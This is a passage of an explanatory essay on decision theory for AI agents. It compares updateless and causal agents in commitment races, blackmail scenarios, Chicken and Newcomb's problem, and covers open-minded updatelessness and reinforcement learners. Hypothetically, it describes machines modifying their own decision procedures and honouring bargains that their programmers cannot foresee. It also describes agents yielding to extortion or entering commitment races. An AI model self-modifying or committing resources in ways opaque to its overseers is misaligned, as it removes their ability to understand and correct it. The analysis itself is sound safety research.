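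The machine that demands 99% of a causal successor's resources could also threaten an updateless agent and make the same demand. A policy of refusing deters only an adversary who predicts the agent's response before committing to the threat. If he commits without predicting it, the policy doesn't deter him, and refusing leads to war.

Two updateless agents can cause the same trouble for each other. DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that if neither lets the other's demand influence its own, they are in effect making their demands simultaneously. Each will demand a lot if it initially thought the other would probably give way.

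Suppose two such agents play the number game, and each thinks the other will write 1 with probability y and 5 otherwise. Each expects to get 9y dollars on average by writing 9 and $5 for certain by writing 5, so each writes 9 if y is above 5/9. If y is above 5/9 for both, both write 9 and get nothing. Both applied the theory correctly, but their prior beliefs about each other were wrong.

A common proposal is for each agent to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones. DiGiovanni agrees that fair demands are generally less risky, because a wider range of agents will accept them. But some agents may be confident that others will back down, and the proposal prevents conflict reliably only if nearly all capable agents adopt it. Sharing a decision theory doesn't ensure this. Two agents with the same theory may still model the problem differently or have learned from different opponents,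 which weakens the logical dependence between their choices.

### Revising the plan when a new possibility comes to mind

An updateless agent ranks policies by its initial beliefs, so it can go badly wrong if those beliefs leave something out. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a forum reference entry that Demski last edited in May 2026, says that updateless decision theory "in some senses, does not learn". The entry describes attempts to let some of the agent's probabilities change without fully updating on evidence.

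*Open-minded updatelessness*, a July 2023 post by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, makes one such attempt using a game of Chicken. Alice plays against a driver who predicts her policy perfectly and responds in his own interest. She loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves while he drives straight, and nothing if she drives straight while he swerves. Her best policy against him is to always drive straight, because he foresees it and swerves.

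But some drivers may go straight no matter what they predict. If c is the probability that Alice has met such a driver, a policy of always driving straight is worth −10c. A policy of swerving whenever the other driver goes straight is worth −1, because an ordinary driver who foresees this will also go straight. Alice should therefore be willing to swerve if c is above one tenth.

Suppose, however, that Alice has never thought of reckless drivers, so she adopts the policy of always driving straight. She first considers them when she sees the other car coming straight at her. A closed-minded updateless agent would keep to its policy, but an open-minded one would ask what probability it should have given to reckless drivers at the outset, and follow the policy that would have been best given that probability. If Alice decides the probability should have been one half, driving straight was worth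 −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

The oncoming car only brings to mind a possibility that Alice's original beliefs should have included, and she still judges her policies from the starting point. In ordinary updating, she would instead treat the car as evidence that its driver is reckless.

An ordinary driver can exploit this open-mindedness. If he foresees that driving straight will make Alice think of reckless drivers and swerve, he will drive straight. She then loses 1 to a driver who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. To prevent this, Macé and colleagues define another version, which returns to the old plan whenever revising it would let an adversary profit. Under that version, Alice would keep driving straight, even at a reckless driver. They show that, in general, no agent can both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best according to its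 revised starting beliefs. They prefer the version that is sometimes exploitable.

The researcher in Retro Blackmail could try something similar with an open-minded agent. He might see from its original source code that it had never considered blackmailers who release the virus regardless of what they predict, and that seeing a virus would make it think of them. Let z be the prior probability that the agent would then assign to such blackmailers. Refusing is worth −150z and paying is worth −100, so the agent would pay only if z was above two thirds.

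A much lower probability is enough to make Alice swerve, because a crash is ten times as bad for her as swerving. For the blackmailed agent, refusing is only 1.5 times as bad as paying. An open-minded agent is therefore much harder to frighten into paying in Retro Blackmail than into swerving in Chicken.

Macé and colleagues don't settle how an agent should choose its starting probabilities, although the outcome depends on them. They also ask when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded. It might do so because others can simulate a closed-minded policy more easily, which would make the policy a more effective commitment. In that case, the pressure to commit early would return.

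### Committing only when it helps

DiGiovanni doubts that agents need an updateless or functional theory to do well. A causal agent can commit in advance whenever the commitment will influence what others do. He disputes claims by Soares and Fallenstein, among others, because he sees no clear pressure that would select for agents that take logical dependence into account.

He applies this to an example in which a market will offer Alice and Bob one of two trades, with equal probability. In one trade, Alice gains $1 million and Bob loses $1. In the other, their positions are reversed. They can't trade between themselves, but if both agree to accept whichever trade comes up, each can expect to gain

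0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1 = $499,999.50.

Soares argues that agents who respect logical dependence profit from such opportunities. DiGiovanni replies that causal agents could make the same profit by committing in advance to accept the trade. If Bob considers the trade only when it would cost him $1, he needs some reason to think that his decision and Alice's determine each other.

DiGiovanni also reinterprets the job interview example from Soares's blog. A candidate who follows causal decision theory has a reason to resolve beforehand to be bold, because doing so helps them behave confidently. Two causal agents that can read each other's code can likewise cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each runs a program that cooperates when the other's program is identical and defects otherwise.

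A commenter objected that if causal agents succeed by committing themselves to act as other theories recommend, then success still favors those theories. DiGiovanni answered that causal agents act like followers of those theories only where a commitment influences other people's predictions. An agent benefits when observers respond in ways that are good for it, but it gains nothing from an act that could have helped only by shaping their expectations if it never had the chance to shape them.

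This answer works for Counterfactual Blackmail but not for Retro Blackmail, where a program that adopts the patch keeps its $100 million even though it has no causal influence over the researcher. If such researchers were common, these programs would grow richer than causal agents, so selection would somewhat favour them.

That selection would be stronger the more often adversaries rely on an agent's original source code and the less often they threaten refusers by mistake. If few adversaries use the original code, a causal agent that commits itself early loses little.

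The commenter also objected that future machines could solve these bargaining problems better than people can. DiGiovanni accepts this for some of the problems, but he thinks early systems might enter commitment races before they were good at reasoning about them, and that people might already have built bad commitments into these systems. He also doubts that decision theory has a single right answer on which all machines would converge. At a minimum, he would instruct machines to be cautious about such decisions when they might have to act without consulting people. He therefore shares Soares and Fallenstein's reluctance to leave everything to the machine, though he rejects their claim that agents need a theory based on logical dependence.

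### Would a causal start be safer?

In an online discussion of decision theory, one participant suggested that a causal starting point might be safer. Suppose a causal machine modifies itself soon after it starts running. Its successor treats everything before that moment as fixed, so it won't make sacrifices to influence earlier events. An updateless machine might do so if it thought some earlier party had based a decision on a prediction of it, and its programmers might have no idea which such bargains it would honour. If the causal machine was also the first of its kind, its new decision procedure would be in place before it met any serious rivals.

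Another participant replied that such a machine would be open to extortion by any earlier machine that could prove what its source code was. The defender of the causal start thought the first machine on Earth would usually win anyway. The other participant was thinking of machines built by alien civilizations, which might be much older.

The defender also argued that programmers could finish the machine sooner if they left decision theory to it. The critic compared this to defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma among developers, each of whom gains by sacrificing safety for speed. He added that causal decision theory isn't defined well enough to program. If forced to pick something good enough, he would choose the updateless theory. It lacks a way to handle mathematical uncertainty, but he thought any very capable machine would need one anyway.

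The proposal for a causal start does not account for the possibility that an agent can treat the past as fixed and still pay because of it, as the causal successor does in Retro Blackmail. A causal start would protect against a machine giving up resources in bargains with parties it has never met, but the machine would still be exposed to anyone who had studied its original program and then made a demand.

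### Do trained systems resemble causal agents?

Programmers don't usually write a decision theory into a system that learns from experience. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines simple programs that estimate the value of each action from past rewards and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In its version of Newcomb's problem, a program that takes one box with probability p earns 10p on average when it takes one box and 10p + 5 when it takes both. Its overall average is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But at any given p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. If the program continues to try both actions and settles on a policy at all, that policy must be to take both boxes, which earns only 5. Similarly, a program of this kind that kept receiving the researcher's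 demand would learn that paying costs $50 million less than refusing.

The result depends on how the program learns. If the program stops exploring, it can settle on taking one box. Bell and colleagues also note earlier work in which programs that assign values to whole policies instead of single actions learn to choose the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. DiGiovanni cites the 2021 result as evidence that some training selects for causal behaviour. The result doesn't establish how language models would choose, since they learn largely from human writing, and Bell and colleagues left even other kinds of reinforcement learning for later study.
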